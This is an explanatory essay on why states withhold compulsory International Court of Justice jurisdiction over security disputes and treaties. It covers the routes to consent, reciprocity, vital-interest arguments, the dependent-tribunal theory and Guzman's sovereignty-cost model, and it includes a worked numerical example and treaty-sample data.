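# Why states avoid compulsory International Court of Justice jurisdiction over security treaties

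## How the International Court of Justice gets authority over a dispute

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It decides legal disputes between states and gives UN bodies non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions. The UN Charter created it in 1945 to succeed the Permanent Court of International Justice, which dated from the League of Nations period. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms. Its judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed.

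Every UN member is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work. However, the Court may hear a case only if the states on both sides have consented to its jurisdiction, meaning its authority to give a binding decision. A state can consent in advance, and another state that has done the same may then sue it without seeking further consent. Lawyers call the Court's authority in such cases compulsory jurisdiction. Governments have given advance consent sparingly, especially for disputes that might involve arms, war or national security. People have long disagreed about whether this caution is justified, and the disagreement depends partly on the details of how consent works.

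### Why consent is required

No court can summon states the way a national court can summon anyone within its country's territory. According to ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, a state that prefers diplomacy need not agree to adjudication, and no court or tribunal can take a case without valid consent from all the parties. Article 33 of the UN Charter requires states to seek a peaceful settlement but preserves their freedom to do so by means "of their own choice".

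The gravity of an alleged wrong does not give the Court jurisdiction. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over armed incursions and invoked some of the most basic rules of international law. The Court held that a breach of such rules is not enough by itself to establish jurisdiction. Tomuschat (2019), in *Article 36*, a commentary on the Statute's article on jurisdiction, regrets this outcome but thinks it correct, since otherwise any armed conflict could come before the Court.

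Governments have twice considered making jurisdiction compulsory for all member states. In 1920 a committee of jurists, drafting a statute for the Permanent Court, proposed that every state joining the court would automatically accept its jurisdiction over legal disputes that diplomacy had failed to settle. The League's Council rejected the idea, and its Assembly did not approve it either. The compromise was an optional clause that let each state choose whether to accept compulsory jurisdiction.

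The same choice came up in 1945. A committee of jurists in Washington put forward two drafts, one close to the old text and one with general compulsory jurisdiction, and New Zealand offered a third that also made jurisdiction compulsory. At the San Francisco conference, which adopted the Charter, most delegates on the responsible subcommittee favoured compulsory jurisdiction. According to Tomuschat, they nevertheless chose the old text because the United States and the Soviet Union firmly opposed the stronger drafts. The new organisation could hardly do without those two states, and the delegates feared that insisting would put agreement on both the Statute and the Charter at risk. The compromise passed by 31 votes to 14.

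Tomuschat defends the requirement of state consent on practical grounds, arguing that states forced to submit to the Court would have an "abysmal" record of obeying its judgments. This is a conjecture, since no world court has ever had the power to hear cases against states without their consent.

### The four routes

The simplest way to consent is a special agreement, in which two states submit one existing dispute to the Court and define the question. Burkina Faso and Niger, for example, asked the Court to determine the course of their boundary between two named points. Because both governments want a ruling, neither normally contests jurisdiction, and lawyers generally expect the loser to comply. Most of these cases concern land or sea boundaries, and special agreements seem to suit disputes that both sides could accept losing. Tomuschat observes that none of the great political conflicts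 that have reached the Court came this way. Those conflicts include the seizure of American hostages in Tehran and Nicaragua's case against the United States.

A compromissory clause is an article in a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to a court or to arbitrators. By 2014, more than 300 treaties in force gave the ICJ jurisdiction, according to the *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which the Swiss foreign ministry wrote with six other governments. Article 22 of the international convention against racial discrimination is a typical clause. It lets any party to a dispute take it to the Court if negotiation and the treaty's own procedures fail to settle it. A state consents when it joins the treaty, perhaps decades before anyone knows what the dispute will be.

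Such a clause gives the Court authority only over disputes about its own treaty. A state that sues under the racial discrimination convention has to show a breach of that convention, and it cannot add a separate claim that its opponent used force unlawfully. The Antarctic Treaty refers disputes to the Court only with the consent of all the parties in each case, so it gives the Court no authority it did not already have. A few regional treaties, by contrast, cover every legal dispute between their members. The best known are the Pact of Bogotá of 1948, in the Americas, and a European convention of 1957, and each had only fourteen parties at the end of 2018.

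Compromissory clauses can surprise the states that accept them. NATO governments did not expect Yugoslavia to invoke the Genocide Convention against their 1999 bombing campaign. They won on jurisdiction, but only after more than five years of proceedings. Tomuschat believes that such risks have led states to leave the Court out of new multilateral treaties. But the Swiss FDFA handbook describes compromissory clauses as fairly common in recent ones, and neither source gives a count to support its statement.

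The optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute, is the broadest route. A state may at any time declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction "as compulsory ipso facto and without special agreement", which means that the declaration takes effect with no further step. The declaration operates only "in relation to any other state accepting the same obligation". It covers legal disputes about the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, any fact that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, and the reparation due for a breach. The list has never mattered in practice because "any question of international law" is so broad.

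Iceland's declaration, deposited on 26 February 2026 and circulated by the UN in *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2026), is only two sentences long. Iceland accepts the Court's jurisdiction, on condition of reciprocity, until it gives notice of withdrawal. Disputes about the law of the sea remain subject to the limits and exceptions in the UN convention on that subject and in Iceland's own declarations under it. Most other states also attach reservations, which are conditions that exclude certain disputes from their consent.

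*Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Iceland's declaration had brought the number of states accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction to 75, about 39 percent of the UN's 193 members. The number has grown slowly, from about 70 in mid-2014 to 73 at the end of 2018. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force. France and the United States withdrew their declarations after the Court had acted against them in particular cases, and Russia and China have never made one.

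Finally, a state can consent after another has already filed a case against it, which is known as *forum prorogatum*. The Court forwards the application to the state being sued and can do nothing more, not even issue an interim order, unless that state agrees. It can agree explicitly or through its conduct, such as by filing a pleading on the substance without contesting jurisdiction. Up to 2018, this had happened in only three cases. France consented to suits by the Republic of the Congo and by Djibouti, and Albania consented in the 1940s in the *Corfu Channel* case, after the United Kingdom sued it on the Security Council's recommendation.

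In *The International Court of Justice*, a presentation by a legal officer at the Court, Bonini (2026) breaks down the grounds for jurisdiction that states invoked in contentious cases from 1946 to 2024. Applicants relied on a compromissory clause alone in 38 percent of cases and on optional clause declarations, with or without a compromissory clause, in another 38 percent. Special agreements account for 12 percent and other means for the remaining 12. The Court did not always accept the grounds invoked. The count also omits some failed attempts, because the International Court of Justice (2019) excludes an application from its statistics if jurisdiction depended on the respondent's later consent and the respondent never gave it.

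### Reciprocity

Two states that have both made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction may have done so on different terms. The Court has jurisdiction only where the two acceptances overlap, and each state may rely on the other's reservations as well as its own.

Suppose that, under the optional clause, Arcadia accepts the Court's jurisdiction over everything except fishing disputes, and Ruritania over everything except disputes arising from armed conflict. If they disagree about a dam on a shared river, either can sue, because neither has excluded the subject. If Ruritania seizes Arcadian trawlers, Arcadia cannot sue, because Ruritania can invoke Arcadia's fishing reservation. If Arcadian troops cross the border, Ruritania cannot sue either, because Arcadia can invoke Ruritania's armed conflict reservation. A government that excludes armed conflict therefore also gives up the chance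 to sue an attacker, unless a treaty separately gives the Court jurisdiction.

When France sued Norway over unpaid loans in the 1950s, France's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters that the French government regarded as essentially within its national jurisdiction. Norway invoked that reservation against France, and the Court dismissed the case. More recently, India sued Pakistan over the trial and sentencing of an Indian national, Kulbhushan Jadhav. India relied solely on a treaty about consular disputes, because Pakistan could have invoked the many reservations in India's declaration against India.

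Reciprocity applies to the subjects a declaration covers, but not to the formal terms for changing or ending it. A state that has promised six months' notice must give it, even if its opponent has reserved the right to withdraw immediately.

### The course of a case

A case opens with an application by one state, or with notice of a special agreement. There must be an actual dispute, which the Permanent Court defined in 1924 as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or interests. The Court determines its jurisdiction by what both states had accepted on the day of filing. Iran deposited a new declaration on 26 June 2023 and sued Canada the next day over the immunity of states and their property. Canada then narrowed its own declaration sharply on 28 August. According to *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny's (2026) study of the Canadian change, the Court will probably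 find jurisdiction because both states appear to have accepted it at the time of filing. Tomuschat describes the Court as entirely consistent on this over many decades, and says a case continues even if a declaration lapses two days after the application. Otherwise, any respondent free to withdraw its declaration with immediate effect could end a case by doing so.

Either party may ask for provisional measures, binding orders that protect the rights in dispute while the case is pending. The applicant often does so on the day it files. The requesting state must show an urgent risk of irreparable harm. At this stage the Court checks only that it appears to have jurisdiction, so a state can be bound by an order well before the judges make a final decision on whether they may hear the case.

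The respondent can then raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court cannot hear the case. These suspend work on the merits, the substance of the claim. The respondent may deny that the Court has jurisdiction, for instance because a reservation applies, or accept jurisdiction but argue that the particular claim is inadmissible. On 7 September 2026, Germany told the judges that they lacked jurisdiction over Nicaragua's claim that German support for Israel was "facilitating genocide" (Agence France-Presse, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026).

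Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the Court itself settles disputes about whether it has jurisdiction. When the applicant relies on a treaty clause, the judges fully examine the legal questions when deciding jurisdiction but usually do not test the facts. They ask whether the alleged conduct, if it took place, could breach the treaty. If the respondent does not appear, the Court checks its jurisdiction on its own initiative and may still proceed to judgment. States choose whether to consent and on what terms, but the Court then decides what those terms mean, which is a large part of the risk for a government whose secrets or soldiers are at stake.

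If the case goes ahead, the parties exchange written pleadings on the merits and argue at public hearings, and the Court gives judgment. It can also decide what reparation a state owes for its breach. The United States disputed part of this power in the *LaGrand* case. Germany had brought the case over two German brothers whom American authorities had not told of their right to consular help and later executed. The Court held that if it has jurisdiction over a dispute, it can also decide on remedies without separate consent. In 2004, in a similar case brought by Mexico, it ordered the United States to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences of the Mexican nationals concerned. If the losing state does not comply, the other may turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter.

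### When the real target is absent

Consent by both parties is sometimes not enough. Under the *Monetary Gold* rule, the Court declines to decide a case if the legal interests of a state that is not a party "would form the very subject-matter of the decision". The rule comes from a 1954 decision. Italy had sued France, the United Kingdom and the United States over gold that they controlled but that belonged to Albania. Italy wanted the gold as compensation for harm that it blamed on an Albanian law, so the Court would have had to rule on whether Albania, which was not a party, had wronged Italy.

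The Court can hear a case even if its judgment would affect an absent state, but not if it would first have to rule on the lawfulness of that state's conduct without its consent. Nauru was able to sue Australia over the exploitation of Nauru's natural resources, although the United Kingdom and New Zealand had administered the territory jointly with Australia, because the Court could judge Australia's responsibility without first judging theirs. Portugal's case against Australia, over a treaty Australia had made with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, failed because the Court would first have had to decide whether Indonesia's occupation of East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia had not consented. Portugal argued that the right of peoples to self-determination, which is owed to all states, should take precedence, but the Court refused to make an exception.

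The rule can matter a great deal in security disputes, since states often act through allies or supply the weapons that others use. For example, much of Nicaragua's suit against Germany depends on what Israel did in Gaza, and Israel is not a party to the case.

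## The argument that vital security interests do not belong in court

The oldest argument for withholding consent is that some interests are too important for a state to leave to judges. Governments wrote this idea into treaties before any world court existed, and diplomats and scholars have since added arguments about survival, hostile judges and the conduct of wars.

### Vital interests, independence and honour

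In 1903 Britain and France agreed to send legal disputes between them to arbitration at The Hague, except those affecting "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either state. Other governments copied this exception over the next decade, including the United States in a series of treaties in 1908. The treaties did not define these terms, so a government that did not want arbitration could usually find a reason to refuse it.

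States still arbitrated often, but mostly over smaller matters. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) uses A.M. Stuyt's survey to count 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989, of which 86 began between 1900 and 1914. Borders were the most common subject, with 90 cases, followed by personal claims with 68. Only eight cases concerned military action.

The exception for honour and vital interests gave governments a right to refuse arbitration, but it did not identify disputes that outsiders were unable to resolve. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats, and killed British fishermen. The incident seriously affected national honour, and there was talk of war. The two governments nevertheless asked a commission of five admirals to establish what had happened. The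 admirals found no justification for the firing, and Russia paid compensation.

Lawyers developed the exception into a general distinction between political disputes and the legal disputes that are suitable for judges to decide. Some call a dispute political because it is important, others because no settled rule covers it. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the Court, replied that a legal question remains legal however important it is.

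A more persuasive version of the argument is based on what the parties want. Suppose a government claims a province because the people there speak its language, while conceding that an old treaty gives the land to its neighbour. A court could interpret the treaty correctly without settling the dispute, because the government wants to change the legal position, not clarify it. This is a reason to doubt that a judgment would help, though it does not show that judges are incapable of giving one.

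The Court has not accepted that a political setting makes a dispute unfit for judgment. In the Tehran hostages case, Iran wrote that the hostages were a marginal part of a much larger quarrel about American interference. The Court replied in 1980 that it would not refuse to decide a legal question merely because the question was part of a political dispute. Governments, however, tend in practice to regard international disputes as fundamentally political, as Ende (1986) notes in *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

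### Acheson on survival

Dean Acheson, a former US Secretary of State, made the best-known version of the argument. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. The administration called this a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Acheson had advised Kennedy during the crisis, and on 25 April 1963 he spoke on a panel about the quarantine at the annual meeting of the American Society of International Law (1963).

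He told the lawyers that the propriety of the quarantine was not a legal issue, because another state had challenged the power, position and prestige of the United States, and law "simply does not deal with" such questions of ultimate power. He added that a law cannot destroy the state that made it, and that "the survival of states is not a matter of law", in a passage that *Self-Defence and Israel in International Law* (1976) reproduces. The reasoning is that states make international law to serve their own purposes, so no state can have agreed to rules that would require its destruction.

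Acheson's claim is about law as a whole, so it is broader than an argument against courts needs to be. It is also hard to reconcile with what the administration did. Colman (2019) reports in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’* that during the crisis Acheson himself held that self-defence, which is a legal justification, was sufficient to justify any military action. Officials worked hard on a legal case that relied on the approval of the Organization of American States. British files show that the case also mattered to London, which backed Washington out of political interest but needed a respectable legal position to keep support at home.

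Other Americans defended the quarantine without placing it beyond the law. MacChesney (1963), writing in the *American Journal of International Law*, argued that it was lawful self-defence. He warned that if lawyers read the UN Charter to forbid such measures, threatened states would take them anyway, acting "either outside or above the law". In contrast to Acheson, Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during the crisis, later said that "In a nuclear world, the survival of nations may depend upon law" (Rusk (1976), in *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds*).

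The things Acheson said were under challenge, such as position and prestige, are also not the same as survival. A great power could describe most of its serious quarrels as challenges to its position or prestige. Governments have continued to use similarly broad language. In an opinion from the nuclear weapons proceedings, a judge remarked on the nuclear-armed states' "flexible references to 'vital security interests'" (International Court of Justice, 1996).

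Dill makes a more careful version of the survival argument in *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law*. Dill starts from domestic law, where a person under attack may use force, but a court can later decide whether the force was necessary and proportionate. When an armed threat endangers a whole political community, however, domestic law tends to let the government decide what survival requires, because the legal system depends on the community surviving.

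Dill argues that international law contains elements of both approaches. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and it must obey the rules on how to fight. These are fixed limits that a court can apply. But the state under attack largely decides what its defence should aim at, how much force is proportionate overall, and when to stop. Dill thinks states should remain free to choose their aims and when to stop, but should not have the power to judge overall proportionality, because that power could let a war escalate until it threatens everyone.

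In Dill's account, the case for leaving such decisions to states depends on weak enforcement. Dill writes that if the international order had robust enforcement, all such decisions should be subject to legal limits that courts could apply.

### Who judges, and what a ruling can do

Even a government that accepts legal limits on the use of force may object to the judges who would apply them, because they come from states with their own alliances and quarrels. A state without a judge of its nationality on the Court may appoint one for its case, but the other judges can outvote that appointee. For decades each permanent member of the Security Council could expect to have a national on the Court, until the United Kingdom lost its seat in the 2017 election and Russia lost its seat in 2023. In Ende's view, the United States withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction in 1985 perhaps mainly because it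 believed the Court's composition was hostile to American interests.

The objection extends to neutral judges, because a judge in The Hague who misjudges a threat does not risk losing office or a war, as a minister does. Posner and Yoo point out that national judges usually share the values of the community they serve, and that a legislature can change the law if it dislikes their rulings. No comparable political community constrains international judges. Posner and Yoo quote Henry Kissinger's warning that international adjudication risked "substituting the tyranny of judges for that of governments".

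The complaint that judges are distant from the consequences of their rulings has some force, but that distance also helps make them neutral. A judge who answered to one of the governments would be more accountable but much less useful to the other government.

A government at war also has a good, more practical reason to fear a ruling, because it may be the only side that the Court can influence. A ruling binds only the states that are parties to the case, and it restrains only those that obey. The enemy may be an armed group, which cannot be a party, or a government that disregards the Court. The United States met this problem as an applicant in December 1979, when it won an interim order for the release of its hostages and Iran ignored it. American forces attempted a rescue the following April, while the case was still pending. The Court made no finding on whether the operation was lawful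 but criticised it as likely to undermine respect for the judicial process.

Finally, open governments are easier to sue and expose. Their legislatures hold inquiries, their officials leak and their newspapers publish, which gives an opponent's lawyers useful material. Their courts may also be open to foreigners. When the US Justice Department (1961) examined a possible blockade of Cuba, almost two years before the missile crisis, it concluded that Cuba, other countries and their nationals could probably test the blockade's legality in American courts, but it was less sure that anyone could raise the matter before the ICJ. The United States, by contrast, had little realistic prospect of challenging Cuban policy in a Havana court.

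In 1985 the United States also complained that it could not use its own acceptance of jurisdiction to bring other states before the Court. This imbalance exists because the optional clause binds only states that choose to accept it. A treaty whose parties all accepted the same compromissory clause would remove the imbalance, but not the difference in available evidence. It is unclear how much that difference has mattered, since Albania, Iran and Serbia have all been respondents despite their fairly closed governments at the time.

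### Soviet, Russian and Chinese refusals

The Soviet government objected early on that no impartial judge existed. At a conference in The Hague in 1922, the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov argued that there were two worlds, one Soviet and one non-Soviet, and no third world from which to take an arbitrator.

The first test came a year later, when the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court for an advisory opinion on whether Russia had obligations to Finland under a 1920 peace treaty and a related declaration on the autonomy of Eastern Carelia. Russia was not a member of the League, regarded the region's status as a domestic matter and refused to take part. The Court declined to give an opinion, reasoning that "no State can, without its consent, be compelled to submit its disputes" to any kind of peaceful settlement (Pax 1985, *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*).

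After 1945 the Soviet Union still insisted on consenting to jurisdiction case by case. When it joined treaties that gave the ICJ jurisdiction, such as the Genocide Convention, it entered reservations requiring every party to a dispute to agree before the ICJ could hear it. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it withdrew these reservations to six human rights treaties, but it did not extend the change to arms control.

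China's reasons are similar. The Philippines began an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. In a position paper the next year, China argued that the dispute was really about territorial sovereignty, that the two countries had agreed to negotiate, and that each state may choose its own means of settlement. It took no part in the case and rejected the award. In June 2016, China and Russia jointly declared that all dispute settlement is based on consent and that states should use means they have agreed on.

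Both governments have nevertheless accepted compulsory dispute settlement in one field, trade, by joining the World Trade Organization, so they do not reject outside judges altogether. They reject them in disputes over territory and security, and the reasons they give concern consent and sovereignty more than whether judges can understand the issues.

### Posner and Yoo's case for dependent tribunals

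Eric Posner and John Yoo, two American law professors, offer a theory of why a tribunal might work better when states consent to each case. They call a tribunal dependent if the states in a dispute choose its members for that dispute, and independent if its judges hold fixed terms and it has compulsory jurisdiction. Most of the scholars they criticise, notably Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, think independence makes international courts more effective.

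The theory begins with two states whose border follows a river. Each would like some of the other's land but stays on its own side because it expects retaliation. In this example, the river then moves. Under treaties between the United States and Mexico, the border moved with the Rio Grande if the river shifted gradually, but stayed where it was if the river jumped to a new course. After a flood in 1864, nobody could establish exactly where the river had been, and both countries claimed a piece of land called the Chamizal Tract.

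A tribunal can help states settle such a dispute by supplying information. It can hear both sides' experts, demand records, and determine what happened and what the treaty means. The loser complies if continued cooperation, including the chance to use tribunals again, is worth more to it than what it has lost. The judgment must therefore fall within the range of outcomes that both states would prefer to deadlock or war. Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to stay within that range. Judges with fixed terms and compulsory jurisdiction have less reason to, and may follow their own ideals or the interests of other states.

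Posner and Yoo use the ICJ as evidence, since its dependence varies with how states consented. Drawing on a study by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, they report the following compliance rates for cases from 1947 to 2003.

| Basis of jurisdiction | Complied | Did not comply | No compliance result | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 85.7% |
| Treaty | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
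| Optional clause | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the 40 percent figure rests on only ten cases. Posner and Yoo also acknowledge that states may send their easier disputes to the Court by special agreement, so the type of dispute could explain the difference.

Their other examples are also mixed. They cite the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, created after the hostage crisis, as a successful dependent tribunal. It had resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims by 2004, but a bank held Iranian money to pay successful American claimants, so compliance did not depend only on Tehran's satisfaction with the judges. In the Chamizal dispute, the model for their theory, the two countries chose the arbitrators, but the United States still rejected the 1911 award dividing the tract, saying the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions.

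### Inability and unwillingness

Much of the case against adjudication conflates the claim that judges cannot decide security disputes with the claim that states will not let them. The first is weak as a general claim. Judges and arbitrators can determine who fired, what a treaty means and whether an armed attack took place. In 1905, a commission of admirals established the facts of the Dogger Bank incident after Britain and Russia agreed to an inquiry. Judges are less suited to deciding how much risk a country should accept or when it can safely stop fighting, because those decisions depend on predictions about an enemy.

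The second claim has much better support. Great powers have refused compulsory jurisdiction over security for more than a century, under very different governments. However, these refusals are evidence of what governments want, and do not establish that they are right to refuse, since they may want to avoid judges because they expect to lose.

These reasons also weaken as a treaty becomes narrower, some faster than others. Parties to an agreement that limits a certain type of equipment might disagree about whether a new model counts or whether an inspector had a right to enter a building. National survival will rarely depend on the answer, and a panel of specialists chosen by both sides would meet much of the objection to hostile judges. Posner and Yoo also think tribunals are best at handling disputes like these, about facts and wording, provided that both states still value the agreement.

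States would still fear losing their freedom to respond if the panel could order them to keep complying with the treaty while it investigated a suspected violation by another party. The parties could reduce that risk by limiting the panel to findings of fact. It would be harder to keep the process from exposing some states more than others, because even a narrow question may require a government to open a military site or reveal how it detected a violation, and an open government would probably find it harder than a closed one to hide what it knew.

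## The argument that security treaties work better without a court

A government can accept that judges are able to rule on arms and war and still prefer a treaty that gives them no role. On this second view, states do better to leave a court out of a security treaty because it would add little and burden them considerably. The view comes mostly from political scientists and from lawyers influenced by economics, who treat a treaty as a contract between self-interested states and ask what each clause does for them.

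### Sovereignty costs

In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal set out an influential account of the drawbacks of using a court. They grade international agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority the parties delegate to outsiders to interpret and apply them. When the parties delegate little, they meet in a committee and bargain. When they delegate more, an outside body may monitor them or give non-binding rulings. When they delegate the most, a court makes binding decisions.

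Binding, precise rules backed by a court make promises more credible because states lose more by breaking them. They also carry sovereignty costs, meaning the loss of control when an outside body can decide matters a state would otherwise decide itself. Abbott and Snidal expect these costs to be low in technical fields and high in national security. A mistaken ruling on missiles could leave a country exposed to attack, whereas one on food labels might reduce its exports. Delegation is therefore likely to be weakest in security, even where the rules are strict. For example, two rivals can agree to an exact number of launchers without letting a third party decide whether either has cheated.

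Softer terms may also attract more states. Abbott and Snidal cite the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which covers exports of arms and sensitive technology. It was much softer than CoCom, the export control body it replaced, and had about twice as many members.

"Sovereignty" is too broad to explain why states accept courts in some treaties and refuse them in others, since every treaty limits a state's freedom. Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, argues that the idea is too malleable to explain much without a clear definition, and offers a more exact theory.

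### Guzman's model

Guzman, an American law professor, asks why states rarely agree to binding settlement by a third party, when they presumably want their treaty partners to comply and a court would discourage cheating. Of 100 treaties that Guzman took from the UN's published series, only 20 provided for such settlement, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties.

Guzman rejects two common explanations for why states avoid compulsory jurisdiction. Some scholars argue that states want to keep control of their disputes through diplomacy, but Guzman responds that states can still negotiate under a treaty with a court clause. At the World Trade Organization, 35 to 40 percent of cases filed settled before a panel began work. Others argue that states fear losing. Guzman replies that a state with many treaties can expect to win some cases and lose others, and that it can ignore a judgment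 it finds intolerable.

Guzman's preferred explanation is that losing before an international tribunal mainly damages a state's reputation, making its future promises less credible, without giving the winner anything of equal value. In an ordinary contract case, by contrast, the winner receives the damages the loser pays. Neither state knows when it signs a treaty whether it will later be the violator, so both may prefer a treaty without a court if the losses from rulings would outweigh the benefit of deterring violations.

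Let *p* be the chance that both states comply without a court clause, and *q* the amount by which a clause raises that chance. Each state gets *P* if both comply. If one breaks the treaty, it gets *N* and the other loses *L*. A ruling costs the violator *R* in reputation, and each state earns some credit, *a*, for having agreed to a court. Adding the two states' payoffs together, the clause is worth including when

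*q*(2*P* + *L* − *N*) + 2*a* > (1 − *p* − *q*)*R*

The left side is the value of the breaches the clause prevents, plus the credit for signing it. The right side is the reputation the states lose through breaches that happen anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania agree to limit a certain type of equipment. On 80 out of 100 occasions, neither would gain by cheating. On another 10, one of them could gain 4 points, and on the remaining 10, one could gain 12. Each time one state cheats, the other loses 15 points. Without a court, a state cheats on all 20 occasions when it could gain.

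Suppose the two states add a court clause. Guzman's basic model assumes that every breach leads to a ruling, but suppose the injured state sues and wins only 60 percent of the time. If a violator loses 10 points of reputation when it loses in court, a state considering a breach expects to lose 6. This prevents the ten small breaches, each of which would gain the violator only 4 points. Since each would also lose the victim 15, preventing all ten leaves the pair 110 points better off. The ten larger breaches still occur, and the violators lose 60 points of reputation. Ignoring any credit for signing, the clause leaves the two states 50 points better off.

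The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. In the high-stakes rows, the gains from cheating and the harm to the victim are ten times larger, but the reputational loss is still 10. Any compensation the court awards equals the victim's full loss.

| Treaty | Breaches with a clause | Value of breaches prevented | Reputation lost | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 10 | 110 | 60 | +50 |
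| Low stakes, 30% chance of a suit | 20 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Low stakes, with compensation | 0 | 140 | 0 | +140 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0 | 120 | −120 |
| High stakes, with compensation | 10 | 1,100 | 60 | +1,040 |

A clause that injured states seldom use can be worse than none, because it damages reputations without deterring anyone. Compensation helps in both settings because it transfers money between the parties without reducing their combined total. Guzman suggests that this is why binding dispute clauses are so common in investment treaties, under which states pay foreign firms for seized assets. But the last row holds only if the loser pays. A state that broke a treaty to gain 120 points would have little reason to pay 150, and nobody could force it to. If states expect the loser to refuse, the result falls back to −120.

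The high-stakes result also depends on holding the reputational loss at 10. If it rose tenfold along with everything else, the clause would prevent the smaller breaches again and leave the pair 500 points better off. Guzman defends this assumption by arguing that a breach under extreme pressure reveals little about how a state treats its ordinary promises. For instance, a country at war on its own soil that neglects an emissions treaty may lose no standing. This is plausible for a state fighting to survive, but less so for one that secretly builds banned weapons in peacetime, because other governments might hold that against it for decades.

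### Who else the model leaves out

Both states have to agree to a clause, so a state that expects to be the more frequent violator will probably refuse unless the other offers something in return. Tribunal errors make agreement harder still because they shift some of the reputational loss onto the more law-abiding state, which then has less reason to want a court. Guzman also counts rulings that go beyond what the parties intended as errors, and suggests that the risk of such rulings could explain why few states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction under the open-ended optional clause.

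The case for leaving out a court also depends on how many states have joined the treaty. Other governments learn from a ruling whom to trust, and Guzman thinks this information is probably worth at least as much in total as the violator loses. The case is strongest for a bilateral treaty, because nearly all of that benefit goes to outsiders, and much weaker for a treaty that most of the world has joined, because the parties receive the benefit themselves.

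Leaving a court out of a treaty can benefit the parties and harm everyone else. If two nuclear rivals agree to keep their disputes private, their neighbours lose a source of reliable information about a danger they face. Guzman's theory can explain why the rivals would choose this, but it does not show that doing so is good for the world.

### What a random sample of treaties contains

Guzman's theory is one of several in which states fit the terms of a treaty to the problem they face. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, made this idea a general research programme. Two countries choosing a common technical standard may disagree about which one to adopt, but afterwards neither gains by departing from it, so they have little use for a judge. A judge is more useful to countries that would each gain by cheating while the other complied.

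Barbara Koremenos then built a data set to test such ideas and described her method in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009). She started with the UN Treaty Series, which publishes the agreements that governments register with the UN. She listed the agreements under selected subject headings, put them in random order and screened them one by one. She removed agreements with only one state as a party, agreements too vague for anyone to check the parties' performance, and agreements that merely arranged negotiations or carried out another treaty. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement addressed, and a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its terms.

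The later sample, from Koremenos (2016), *(Re)discovering the continent*, has 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The economic agreements cover investment, finance, monetary matters and agricultural commodities, so they do not represent trade treaties in general. About half of the 234 agreements have some provision on disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice as high for human rights agreements.

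This is consistent with Guzman's count of 20 in 100, because Koremenos includes provisions that only encourage friendly negotiation, whereas Guzman counted only those that provide for a binding decision by a third party. Both counts suggest that treaties without a court are common well outside security.

Security agreements differ more clearly in how they deal with violations. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, but far fewer security and environmental agreements do. International organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. So governments that agree to disarm are often willing to let outsiders check on them.

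The human rights figures are hard to explain with a simple theory of sovereignty costs. Few subjects touch a government's authority more closely than the treatment of its own citizens, yet human rights agreements often include procedures for settling disputes. This may be partly because states protect themselves in other ways. Thirty-two percent of the human rights agreements carried reservations when they entered into force, compared with 1 percent of the economic ones.

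### What does the work of a court

If no court will punish a violation, the other party has to make cheating unattractive. The simplest way is reciprocity, in which each side complies as long as the other does and can resume the banned activity if the other stops complying. This works best when both expect to deal with each other for a long time. But the political scientist James Fearon argued, in Koremenos's summary, that a long future also makes agreement harder to reach, because each side bargains harder over terms it may have to live with for decades.

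Reciprocity requires each side to know what the other is doing. According to *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), treaties vary considerably in how they provide this information. Some depend on states' own reports, which are often unreliable. Some let private groups raise complaints, while others allow only governments or a central body to do so. Inspections can matter more to the parties than any judge would. When the START treaty on American and Russian nuclear arms expired in 2009, the United States went more than a year without on-site inspections, which many experts considered a grave loss.

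Inspectors may report an ambiguous finding, and the parties may disagree about what a rule means. Consultation lets them correct a mistake or clarify the text without accusing anyone in public. If consultation fails, a state can withdraw, but usually only if the treaty expressly allows it, because the general law of treaties presumes that a state may not withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal. A notice period gives the other parties time to respond. Many agreements also expire on a fixed date, which limits how long a state is bound by a bad bargain.

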